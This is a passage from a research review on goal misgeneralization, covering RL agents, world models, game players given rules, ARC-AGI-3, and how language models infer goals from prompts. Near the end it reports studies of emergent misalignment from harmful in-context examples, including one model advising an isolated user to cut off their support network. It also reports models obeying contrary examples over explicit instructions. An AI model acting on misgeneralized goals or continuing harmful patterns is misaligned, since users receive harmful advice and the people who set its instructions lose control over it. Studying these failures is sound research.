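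The effects of combining or transforming objects are the same in every task. The agent sees the whole grid and a description of the goal object, but not the recipe. It gets a reward of 1 for making the goal object and −1 for a combination that uses up something the recipe needs.

Agents trained on one set of tasks, $d_{i-1}$, and then moved on to another, $d_i$, where they continued to learn. The researchers defined the transfer gap as

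$$\Delta_i=S_{\text{start}}(d_i)-S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1}),$$

where $S$ is the share of episodes in which the agent succeeds. A gap of zero means that the agent starts the new tasks at the success rate it had reached on the old ones.

In the first experiments, the tasks changed once, to a new set of 10,000 unseen layouts or object assignments, or 256 unseen topologies. Increasing the variety of the first set along any of these three axes brought the gap closer to zero with two different learning algorithms. Only variety in topology also helped agents retain the old tasks after training on the new ones. Seth and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse the same order of steps when the layout or the objects change, but needs a new order for a new topology.

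The test was repeated in PointMass, a continuous-control environment where the agent moves objects by bumping into them. As the number of object assignments rose from 1 to 1,000, the gap shrank from about −0.95 to about −0.5. Since a success rate can't be above 1, the agent with one assignment must have gone from near-perfect success to almost none. The agent with 1,000 could have started the new tasks at about 50% success at most, which is a big improvement, but much of what it had learned still didn't transfer.

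The results were different when agents went through ten sets of tasks in a row. With 16 layouts and 16 topologies in each set, the success rate at the end of a set rose from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, agents started each new set about as well as they had finished the last, but hardly improved while training on it. Their final success rate was 0.79 on the third set and 0.81 on the tenth. Their success rate on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 after they had stopped training on it.

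Seth and colleagues think that training kept improving what all the tasks had in common, at the expense of what was specific to each new set. Larger networks, a transformer memory and three continual-learning methods all failed to restore steady improvement. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a simulated physics environment where the goal is always to make a green object touch a blue one without touching a red one.

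If the tasks shared a proxy goal, continued training could presumably strengthen that too, but these experiments couldn't have detected it. A Banyan agent that fails may have misunderstood the description or may not know the recipe, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. The grid also contains only the starting ingredients for the current recipe, so an agent might be able to guess the goal without using the description. A test of goals could supply the ingredients for two complete recipes, name the object the agent had made less often in training, and record which object the agent made.

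### World models that adapt to new rules

Knowledge of how the world works can transfer separately from any goal. Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied world models, networks that predict the results of actions, in *Scaling to Adapt*. In one of their environments, MechanismGrid, hidden rules change what the movement commands do. They trained models on one rule at a time and tested them on pairs of rules that had never occurred together. With no information about the new environment, the models predicted the result of a move correctly 31.6% of the time. Given 256 recorded moves from that environment, they reached 69.3% with no change to their weights.

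In a separate group of models, the researchers altered the recorded moves to find out what mattered. Moves from a different maze with the same rules worked as well as the original ones, but repeating a single move 256 times gave little benefit. Moves from an environment with the wrong rule reduced accuracy to 22.0%, compared with 31.8% with no recorded moves. So the models did use the evidence, and misleading evidence was worse than none, much as it was for the agent with the anti-expert.

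To turn predictions into behaviour, the researchers wrote a planner that searches for actions leading towards a goal image. Because they built the search themselves, the experiment doesn't test whether training on varied tasks makes networks learn to search. The success rate rose from 7.7% with no recorded moves to 42.3% with 256.

The goal was given as an image, which new rules of movement couldn't alter. But the planner relied on a learned estimate of how far each predicted result was from the goal, and that estimate could be wrong in new situations. In a second environment, KeyDoor, the researchers replaced the estimate with exact distances and also gave the planner an exact way to decode the predictions. Success rose to nearly 100% with the better-trained models. Their predictions were therefore good enough, and the earlier failures came from errors in decoding them or in estimating the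 distance to the goal. This is fairly close to a test of whether the planner was pursuing the wrong goal, but it changed two things at once, and the success rate doesn't show where the planner was heading when it failed.

More training didn't always help. In MechanismGrid, the benefit of recorded moves for navigation peaked at 45.9 percentage points and fell to 26.6 at the largest training budget. Prediction error on unseen pairs also rose late in training, even as error on the single rules fell. Similarly, when the regression network had fewer training tasks than its threshold, extra training made it worse at new ones. Yan and colleagues didn't vary the number of rules, so it's unclear whether more rules would prevent the decline.

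### Robots that learn to pick up new objects

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) took a robot model that could already follow many written instructions and trained it further in simulated homes, varying the number of tasks from 1 to 144. Each task was to pick up an object. They then tested the model on familiar objects in new scenes and on six new objects.

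Training on a single task made the model worse at picking up new objects. Training on more tasks made it better, but how much better depended on the training method. Methods that use a critic, a network that estimates how good each action is, worked best. They improved on the original model by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts generalized much less.

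The researchers also varied objects and scenes separately. Training with one object in up to 16 scenes hardly improved performance on new objects, but training with more objects, in one scene each, improved performance on both new objects and new scenes. Transfer also depended on how similar the objects were. For example, training on spatulas helped with knives more than training on boxes did. When the critic only chose among actions proposed by the original model, success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% after the training set grew to include bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. This looks more like adapting the most similar learned skill than applying a general method for picking things up.

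The instruction named the object, and every task rewarded the same kind of success. If a robot failed with the wine bottle, the success rate can't show whether it lost its grip or reached for a more familiar object, as the robot models in *When Vision Overrides Language* often did. Recording which object the robot reaches for would help distinguish these failures.

### Language models that use tools

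In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison between variety and quantity for language models. They generated training tasks for a small model, Qwen3-8B, using 373 real tools for general use, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. After training on about 51,000 examples, the model improved by an average of 22 percentage points on nine benchmarks outside its training.

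One study tested the effects of tool variety and amount of data separately. It trained one series of models on 12,000 examples while expanding the range of tools from one domain to four. It trained another series using only web search and browsing, while raising the number of examples from 12,000 to 48,000. The models with the widest range of tools did better on the outside benchmarks than the models trained on four times as much data. The questions changed along with the tools, so either could be responsible.

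Training in a single environment can produce some transfer. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model on 1,000 customer-support tasks at one simulated company. Its success rate on held-out tasks at that company rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, and its scores on three outside benchmarks rose by between 4.5 and 7.4 points. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the environment. They didn't compare it with a narrower or broader one, so it's unclear how much variety contributed to the gains.

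All these models received their task in writing, and the benchmarks scored whether they completed it. The most suggestive result for goals comes from Chen and colleagues. WebExplorer-8B, a model specialized in web research, scored 17.8% on a benchmark that uses a medical records system, while the general model Qwen3-8B scored 38.4% without any of this training. Chen and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to rigid routines, such as repeated searching and browsing. If a model can still use other tools but searches for information when asked to update a record, its failure would be closer to goal misgeneralization than to the loss of a skill. Only the model's individual actions could show whether it had instead forgotten how to use those tools.

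## When the goal is stated in rules or instructions

A general game player receives an exact statement of its goal in the game's formal rules. When the rules change to state a new goal, the player can pursue it without any training. Instructions in ordinary language leave more room for error. Some games don't describe the goal at all, so the player has to discover the goal before pursuing it.

### Rules that a program can read

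Michael Genesereth designed the Game Description Language (GDL) as part of Stanford University's General Game Playing project. It debuted at the first general game playing competition held by AAAI, a society of AI researchers (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2014). According to Wikipedia's *Game Description Language*, Genesereth pointed out that IBM's Deep Blue could play chess at grandmaster level but couldn't play draughts. GDL can describe both games, so one program can play both.

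A GDL description lists the facts that hold in the opening position and gives everything else as logical rules: `legal` for the permitted moves, `next` for their effects, `terminal` for the end of the game and `goal` for each player's payoff, from 0 to 100. From these rules a program can generate any position reachable from the current one, so it can search for good moves without knowing anything else about the game. It can use the time before the first move to translate the rules into faster code or to start searching.

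In GDL, the payoff rules are separate from the rules for moving. A GDL player is therefore a search program whose goal can be replaced, which its programmers intended.

### Reversing the payoff

In ordinary noughts and crosses, the player with the crosses has these payoff rules, leaving aside the one for draws:

```
(<= (goal xplayer 100) (line x))
(<= (goal xplayer 0)   (line o))
```

The symbol `<=` means "if", so the first rule gives this player 100 points if there is a line of crosses. To make a completed line lose, one only has to swap the two numbers, and do the same for the other player:

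```
(<= (goal xplayer 0)   (line x))
(<= (goal xplayer 100) (line o))
```

Suppose it is crosses' turn in the position below, where numbers mark the empty squares.

```
X  X  3
O  O  6
O  8  X
```

A search to the end of the game gives each move the following value for crosses, assuming that noughts replies as well as possible.

| Move | Ordinary game | Reversed game |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100: completes the top row and wins | 0: completes the top row and loses |
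| 6 | 0: noughts wins at 3 | 0: noughts plays 8, and crosses has to complete a line at 3 |
| 8 | 0: noughts wins at 3 or 6 | 100: noughts has to complete a line at 3 or 6 |

The same program chooses 3 under the old rules and 8 under the new ones. It doesn't have to lose a game first.

The board is the same in both games, so a network that has trained only on the ordinary game and receives only the board as input will still play 3 if it learned to play 3 here.

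AlphaZero has features of both, since it combines tree search with a trained network. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. During play, the search uses the rules to generate positions, while the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. If someone reversed the payoff in the rules but kept the old network, the search would find the right move in the position above, because it could reach the end of every line of play. In the opening of a long game, most lines would stop at positions that only the network could evaluate, and the network would still rate the side that was winning under the old payoff as ahead.

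### Where a wrong aim can enter

The same problem can affect a player that has read the rules correctly. Suppose a player can look only one move ahead in the reversed game and judges unfinished positions by a formula that works well in the ordinary game. The formula counts the lines where the player has two marks and an empty square, then subtracts the number of such lines the opponent has.

Square 3 ends the game, so the player applies the true payoff and avoids it. Square 6 gives crosses two such lines and leaves noughts with one, for a score of +1. Square 8 gives crosses one and leaves noughts with two, for a score of −1. The player therefore chooses square 6, which loses, over square 8, which wins. It has a correct statement of the goal but pursues the goal of the ordinary game whenever its search stops before the end of the game.

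Looking two moves further ahead would solve the problem here, as would finishing the game many times with random moves and averaging the payoffs. After 6, half of the random continuations end well for crosses, and after 8 they all do, so averaging picks the right move. Random play is a poor guide to what a good opponent would do, but this method at least uses the current payoff.

These remedies work because the search eventually reaches a payoff taken from the rules. An agent that has to learn its measure of success has no such check. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of what its actions do and a learned model of reward. If the reward model has a systematic bias, a more accurate model of its actions' effects can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

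A player can also misread the rules. This is unlikely when the rules are written in GDL, which has a precise meaning, but more likely when a language model has to interpret an English description.

### Language models that write the rules as code

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn written rules into a Python program. Much like a GDL description, the program lists legal moves, updates the position, detects the end of the game and calculates the payoffs. A standard tree search then uses the program to choose moves, so the language model has to interpret the rules but doesn't have to play the game well.

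Besides the rules, the model received records of five games. The researchers turned each recorded step into tests of whether the program reproduced the position, the legal moves and the reward. When the program failed a test, the model received the error and revised the code. During play, the search ran 1,000 simulations before each move.

The researchers tried ten two-player games, including four they invented so that the model couldn't have seen them. In the five games without hidden information, the search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves, and did about as well as a search that used the true rules. In the five games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, the search beat or matched Gemini in all but one.

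Gin rummy was the hardest game to model. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still predicted only 75–79% of held-out steps correctly. Lehrach and colleagues suspect the cause was the intricate scoring, which involves several stages of laying off cards and counting what remains. Scoring determines the payoff, so an error there could direct the search toward the wrong goal. The agent still did better than Gemini, but Gemini was a very weak opponent that often forfeited.

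Tests based on recorded games also check payoffs less thoroughly than moves. If a game gives a payoff only at the end, five recorded games contain five final payoffs and many more ordinary steps. Five payoffs would probably be enough for reversed noughts and crosses, because a program with the familiar payoff would fail as soon as a recorded game ended with a completed line. But the tests could easily miss a special payoff for a rare ending.

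*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines this weakness. It confirms on noughts and crosses and Connect Four that searching with generated code beats asking the language model for moves. But it concludes that accuracy on random games doesn't guarantee that a program is good enough to play with. Suppose a rule matters in one random move out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 random moves has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a strong opponent might steer towards the positions where it applies.

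Another successor, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), is about getting smaller models to write such programs. Here too, strong play depends on the program having the right meaning as well as valid syntax. Because the payoff is a short piece of code, a person can check it before the game begins, which is easier than inspecting the goal of a trained network.

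### Goals given in language

*Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (2023) tests only whether a language model can turn an instruction into a formal goal for a planning program. When the instruction spelled out exactly how to stack some blocks, close to 100% of the goals were correct. In another task only about 50% were correct, because the model got the order wrong when the instruction listed the blocks from top to bottom.

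The model also tended to copy the worked example in its prompt. If the example had two stacks, the model might produce a goal with two stacks even though the instruction asked for four. Even a good planner would then build the wrong stacks. Current language models presumably make fewer such errors, but any system that separates translation from planning can fail this way.

An agent that learns to follow instructions through reinforcement learning may also have to learn what the words mean during the same training. Giulio Starace's master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), tries to reduce goal misgeneralization by specifying tasks better. It links misgeneralization to causal confusion, where an agent relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause of its reward.

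Telling the CoinRun agent to "get the coin" would name the intended goal, which the training levels alone never separated from "go right". But if the coin were always at the right-hand end when the agent received this instruction, the agent could ignore the words or learn that they mean "go right". Language should help more if the agent already knows what a coin is, or if its training includes other instructions that require it to go elsewhere in the same level. A fair test would therefore keep the levels and rewards the same, and vary both the instruction and what the agent knew about the words beforehand.

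*STEVE-1* (2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft and can follow either text or a short video. When the prompt was a video of someone punching a cow, the agent sometimes ran to the nearest animal and punched that instead. This is a sensible substitute only if there is no cow nearby.

More training data seemed to help. When the instruction was to look up and punch a tree to get wood, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air, while a version trained on more data walked to a tree first. The developers observed this difference but did not measure a trend, and the first version may simply have lacked a skill the task required. *When Vision Overrides Language* provides more direct evidence, because its robot models could competently carry out a familiar task while ignoring the instruction to do a different one.

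### Games that don't state the goal

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test agents that receive no useful statement of the goal. It has 135 handmade puzzle games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo an action and click any cell. The standard prompt for a language model includes "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," but doesn't explain what counts as winning.

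According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has to explore, model how the game works, decide what to aim for and plan how to get there. A level ends when the player meets its win condition, so finishing the first level, which is deliberately easy, gives strong evidence about the goal of later ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so players can't rely on those to identify the goal.

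The score for each completed level compares the number of actions the agent took, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. The foundation included a game only if at least two people had solved it without instructions.

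When the benchmark came out, the best model in the foundation's tests scored 0.50%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. So the strongest models can now find and achieve unstated goals in games of this kind.

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness,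 at 81.2%.

Smaller systems can also do well if they test their ideas systematically. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard while running on a single graphics processor. Its agents try a few actions at a time to test hypotheses about the rules, then record in files which ones they have confirmed or ruled out. They don't train on the test games, so everything they learn about a game stays in these files and in the model's context.

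Another agent, Tycho, can write an executable model of a game and try to falsify it before using it to plan. This resembles the method of Lehrach and colleagues, except that Tycho has to infer the rules and the win condition from play. Tycho scored 100% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The public games are easier than the private ones, and their designers don't regard scores on them as a valid measure of general progress.

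### Finding the goal and reaching it

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 could mean that the agent never worked out how to win, or that it knew how but couldn't do it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked for the causes in 160 replays and reasoning traces from two earlier models, both of which scored below 1%. Coding agents did much of the analysis, and people checked the findings.

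In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out how to rotate and place a shape, but it seems not to have found the goal. It tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the goal, and mistook changes in the top row of the screen for progress. In another game, GPT-5.5 noticed two target outlines and a second character it could control, which was apparently much of what it needed, but it never committed to a plan that used them.

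Opus 4.7 completed the first level of that second game in 37 actions even though it wrongly thought that clicking teleported the active character. The next level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. As in CoinRun's training levels, nothing in the first level distinguished the wrong theory from the right one, but here the mistake arose during a single game, with the model's weights fixed.

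Both models also tended to treat new games as familiar ones, including Tetris, Sokoban and CoinRun. The regression networks trained on few tasks similarly treated every new task as one they knew. A player that applies a familiar game's rules to a new game can also adopt the familiar game's goal. For example, a player that mistakes a puzzle for Breakout may start trying to clear bricks.

The models' most common failure was to identify what an action did but not how it fitted into the game as a whole. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 identified that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but didn't infer that it had to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82 when OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels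 with a harness that kept its reasoning between moves. Part of the difficulty may therefore be remembering a theory of the game long enough to test and use it.

The results for GPT-6 Astra support this, because the model did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once frontier models understand a game's mechanics, they generally act about as efficiently as people. If so, most of the remaining difficulty is in working out the game, though that includes learning the rules as well as finding the goal.

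To separate finding the goal from reaching it, an experimenter could tell the agent the win condition and nothing else. Let $g$ be the share of levels where the agent finds the win condition unaided, and $r$ its success rate once it knows the condition. If it never wins by luck, its ordinary success rate is $g\times r$. A rate of 30% could mean that it finds the goal in 30% of levels and always reaches it, or that it always finds the goal and reaches it 30% of the time. The agent's success rate when told the goal is an estimate of $r$, and dividing the ordinary success rate by $r$ gives $g$.

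*DiG-bench* (2026) comes fairly close to this by comparing how models play discovery games with and without the rules. But the full rules explain how the game works as well as how to win, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing the goal. The paper also includes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, in which people no longer needed fewer steps than models. This suggests that some of the models' difficulty with the original games came from interpreting the grid, although the text versions are not exact copies.

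High scores also need careful interpretation, because a model may have trained on many games of the same kind. The Decoder reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the same genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the pattern doesn't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

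A model that names the goal before it acts must be relying on what the game looks like and what it learned in training. This is efficient when the new game resembles the old ones. A better test of goal generalization would use a game that looked familiar but had its win condition reversed, like the noughts and crosses example. It would count how many times the model failed before it tried to do the opposite.

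## How language models take a goal from their context

Outside games, too, a language model usually has to infer its goal from its prompt. Its weights are the same whether it translates a sentence or summarizes it, so the difference has to come from the prompt. But a prompt often fits more than one goal, and training determines how the model responds to it.

### Predicting text as preparation for many tasks

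In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Nobody has to list the tasks or write a reward for each one, because predicting text often involves doing a task. To continue a list of countries and their capitals, for example, a model has to infer what the list is about and recall the next capital. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that training on any sequences whose earlier parts help predict the rest can produce a kind of in-context learning. On this view, adapting to an instruction, playing a role and extending a series of numbers are related to learning from worked examples.

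A prompt then works much like the evidence that a meta-learned agent collects about its task. If $c$ is the prompt and $k$ is a possible task, an ideal predictor would give a continuation $y$ the probability

$$p(y\mid c)=\sum_k p(k\mid c)\,p(y\mid k,c).$$

The first factor is how probable each task is given the prompt, and the second is how probable the continuation would be in that task. Real networks only approximate this calculation. The regression experiments showed that a network trained on enough tasks can work out new tasks instead of choosing among those it was trained on.

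*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) uses a prompt that pairs Germany with Berlin and then gives Japan, to test whether a model recognizes the task as "capital". But "name the largest city" fits the example equally well, and the answer to both tasks is Tokyo. The two tasks give different answers only for a country like Australia, where the capital is Canberra and the largest city is Sydney. Adding Canada and Ottawa to the prompt would rule out "largest city", because Canada's largest city is Toronto, but adding France and Paris wouldn't, because Paris is both the capital and the largest city.

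### Recognizing a task or learning a new rule

A model that answers "Tokyo" has recognized a familiar task. It is harder to show that a model has learned a new rule from its prompt, because both abilities usually lead to the same answer. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated the two abilities by changing the labels in the examples. They tested models with up to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets, covering topics such as sentiment and toxic language.

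In some prompts, the researchers assigned the usual labels at random, so a glowing film review might have the label "negative". A model can still tell from such examples that the task is to judge sentiment, but it can only do well by applying what it already knows. In other prompts, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removed any wording that hinted at the task. The model then had to learn from the examples which label went with which kind of text.

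With random labels, even models with 350 million parameters beat guessing by about 5 to 10 percentage points after eight examples, but larger models and more examples barely helped. With arbitrary symbols, small models did badly however many examples they were given, while large ones kept improving. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these models might be matching the symbols to concepts from pretraining. That seems likely for sentiment, because the model can already recognize a positive review and only has to learn that "7" stands for "positive".

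Later work supports the distinction between task recognition and task learning. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links the two abilities to different attention heads.

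Swapping the labels is a harder test because the examples contradict what the model already knows. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the swapped labels in about 52% of cases on two sentiment datasets, which is close to chance. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, could learn swapped labels on some tasks. So small models can learn a reversed rule, but whether they do depends heavily on the task. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed many more examples to adopt swapped labels than to adopt a new persona.

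### The model that asked "What's 6?"

An early example of goal misgeneralization in a language model came from a prompt that was consistent with several goals. In 2022, Shah and colleagues had Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, play a computer that evaluates expressions such as $x+y-3$. The prompt first described the computer, which could handle zero or more unknown variables, asked for any missing values, and gave the answer once it had them all. Ten example dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns. The computer asked for the two values in turn and then gave the answer.

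The researchers then tested expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each case. They measured the probability that Gopher would continue with a question or with an answer. Gopher adapted correctly to one and three unknowns. But when the user entered 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?" The user typed 6, and Gopher gave the correct answer, 8.

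Several goals fit the ten examples equally well. They lead to different numbers of questions in the test:

| Goal | No unknowns | One | Two (as in the examples) | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each unknown value, then answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ask at least one question, and answer once all values are known | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ask exactly two questions, then answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Gopher's behaviour fits the goal in the second row. The prompt's written description supported the goal in the first row, because it explicitly covered expressions with no unknowns. Only the description, not the examples, contained the information needed to tell the goals apart.

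Repeated wording may explain this better than goals do. The computer's first line began with "What's" in all ten examples, and *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that features repeated across examples make a model more likely to reproduce a pattern. Gopher also had no further training in following instructions. It was continuing a document, and after ten dialogues that opened with a question, another question was a reasonable prediction. But repetition alone doesn't explain why Gopher asked one question when there was one unknown and three when there were three, so it had apparently picked up most of the intended rule.

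There seems to be no published rerun of this experiment on current models, which would probably answer 8. Newer models still settle on one reading of an ambiguous request without any sign of doubt. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave models programming tasks with missing details. On 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved the same way, so a user could not have detected the ambiguity by sampling several answers.

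### When examples contradict an instruction

Gopher's examples were consistent with its instructions. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested what a model does when the two conflict. A user told the model to answer every question in a certain way, for instance with "USA". The researchers then inserted up to 50 replies, presented as the model's own, that all followed a different pattern, such as answering "EU". Finally, they asked a new question and recorded whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern.

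They tested 13 models. In some tests the model had to repeat a fixed word or phrase, and in others it had to write a full response, such as a translation into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over different numbers of contrary replies.

| Model | Fixed word or phrase | Full response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
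| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

Nearly all the models followed the instruction after one contrary reply. After three contrary replies, only six of the 13 still followed it more than half the time in tasks with fixed phrases. Size and general ability explained little of the difference between models. Qwen3 235B did far worse than the much smaller Llama 3.3 70B, and scores on a hard science test didn't significantly predict robustness in either kind of task.

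Training mattered more. Camassa and Shiller compared three training stages of OLMo, an open model, and found the largest gain after the stage that trains on preferences between answers. In a separate comparison, reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's rate from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% on full responses. Hermes-4 sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning but then gave the other one.

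The content of the instruction also mattered, especially for Claude Opus 4.6. With fixed phrases, it followed 87% of instructions that agreed with its trained values or with the facts, such as an instruction to say that the earth is round, but only 6% of those that conflicted with them. A model that appears to follow a stated goal can therefore be acting partly on a goal learned in training. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests for this directly by giving small models a familiar task with an unusual instruction. The models sometimes produce the standard correct answer when the instruction calls for something else, so lack of skill doesn't explain the failure.

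Two instructions can also conflict. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it standing instructions, and a user may then ask for something incompatible. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) put such conflicts into realistic text. The later instruction prevailed more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, even though order alone is a poor guide to whose instruction should count.

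*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) tried to correct this by training models on prompts in which two goals compete. The training made models better at following the higher-priority instruction in all ten categories tested. It also helped when added to existing training on other kinds of conflict. We would expect this if models need to see cases where goals conflict to learn which part of a prompt sets the goal.

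### Examples that change more than the task

Examples can also influence a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. Researchers first observed this after fine-tuning, when models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour began giving harmful answers on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) then showed that examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights. It explained the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritize the context made the misalignment worse.

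In those prompts, the harmful answers appeared as earlier responses, with a space for the model to add the next one. The model might therefore have been affected by reading harmful text or by an implicit request to continue it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations by showing a model the same eight harmful answers either as examples of its own responses or as extracts from documents. The answers gave reckless advice about either personal finance or extreme sports. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. Another model judged whether each answer was coherent and harmful, and people who didn't know the conditions checked a sample.

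Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers more often with the examples than with the documents, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports. The rate with the documents stayed below 1%. The gap appeared with each of ten separate sets of eight answers. On questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime, the rates with the examples were still 28.6% for finance and 31.4% for sports. In one case, the model advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their existing social support to force themselves to adapt.

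Further controls showed that the model gave harmful answers only when it treated the harmful text as behaviour to continue. The question-and-answer format had no effect when the prompt described the answers as mistakes to avoid. Asking the model to continue the style of the documents raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 68.0% for finance. The same request with safe documents of the same length produced no harmful answers.

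Eight reckless answers about money fit both the goal "give risky financial advice" and the broader goal "be reckless", and Gemini often behaved as if it had adopted the broader one. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following could explain much of this, because a request to continue a harmful style is a request for harm. That explanation works well for the prompts with an explicit request, but less well for the original examples, which contained no request to be reckless about anything else.

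The effect varied a lot between models. Grok 4.1 had a smaller gap of 10.9 points for finance, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had none. The source of the text also made a difference for some models. When the researchers added a request to continue the style, Grok gave harmful answers 35.2% of the time if the financial advice appeared in its own earlier turns, but less than 2% if it came from a software tool. Both sources affected Gemini about equally. A system message telling Gemini to treat the text as untrusted evidence reduced its rate of harmful answers from 40–56% to zero in all four tests.

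More examples didn't always have more influence. Gemini's gap for finance was largest with two to eight examples and shrank with longer prompts because Gemini refused more often. So a model may detect and resist a long run of harmful examples, even though long runs of harmless ones made many models abandon their instructions.

### Rewards in the prompt

Feedback could help a model choose between goals that fit its examples equally well. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed a model its earlier attempts at a problem, each with a numerical reward, and asked it to try again. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24, with rewards based on its own estimates of how promising each step was. After 50 rounds, it had solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% when the researchers took the best of many independent attempts. Performance fell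 when they set every reward to zero, which suggests that the rewards helped.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They reversed the rewards, so that the best attempts appeared the worst, and the model improved almost as much as before. Using random rewards or none also made little difference. They then held the earlier attempts fixed and tested six models on programming problems, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. Seeing the attempts helped in 147 pairs, and in 133 of these, random or reversed rewards worked at least as well as the true ones.

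Showing the model earlier attempts mainly made it repeat them. With no attempts in the prompt, 16.3% of the model's programs matched one of the ten that the researchers had collected. Showing it those ten raised the share to 34.3%. Labelling them all as failures only lowered the share to about 27%, and telling the model to try a different direction left it at about 30%. Replacing the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong lowered it to about 12%.

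*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports similar behaviour in small models that use tools. On its worst task, a model made the same failing call six times. When the software blocked exact repeats, the model added fragments to the same call instead of reconsidering it. So when an example and the feedback about it conflict, the example often has more influence.

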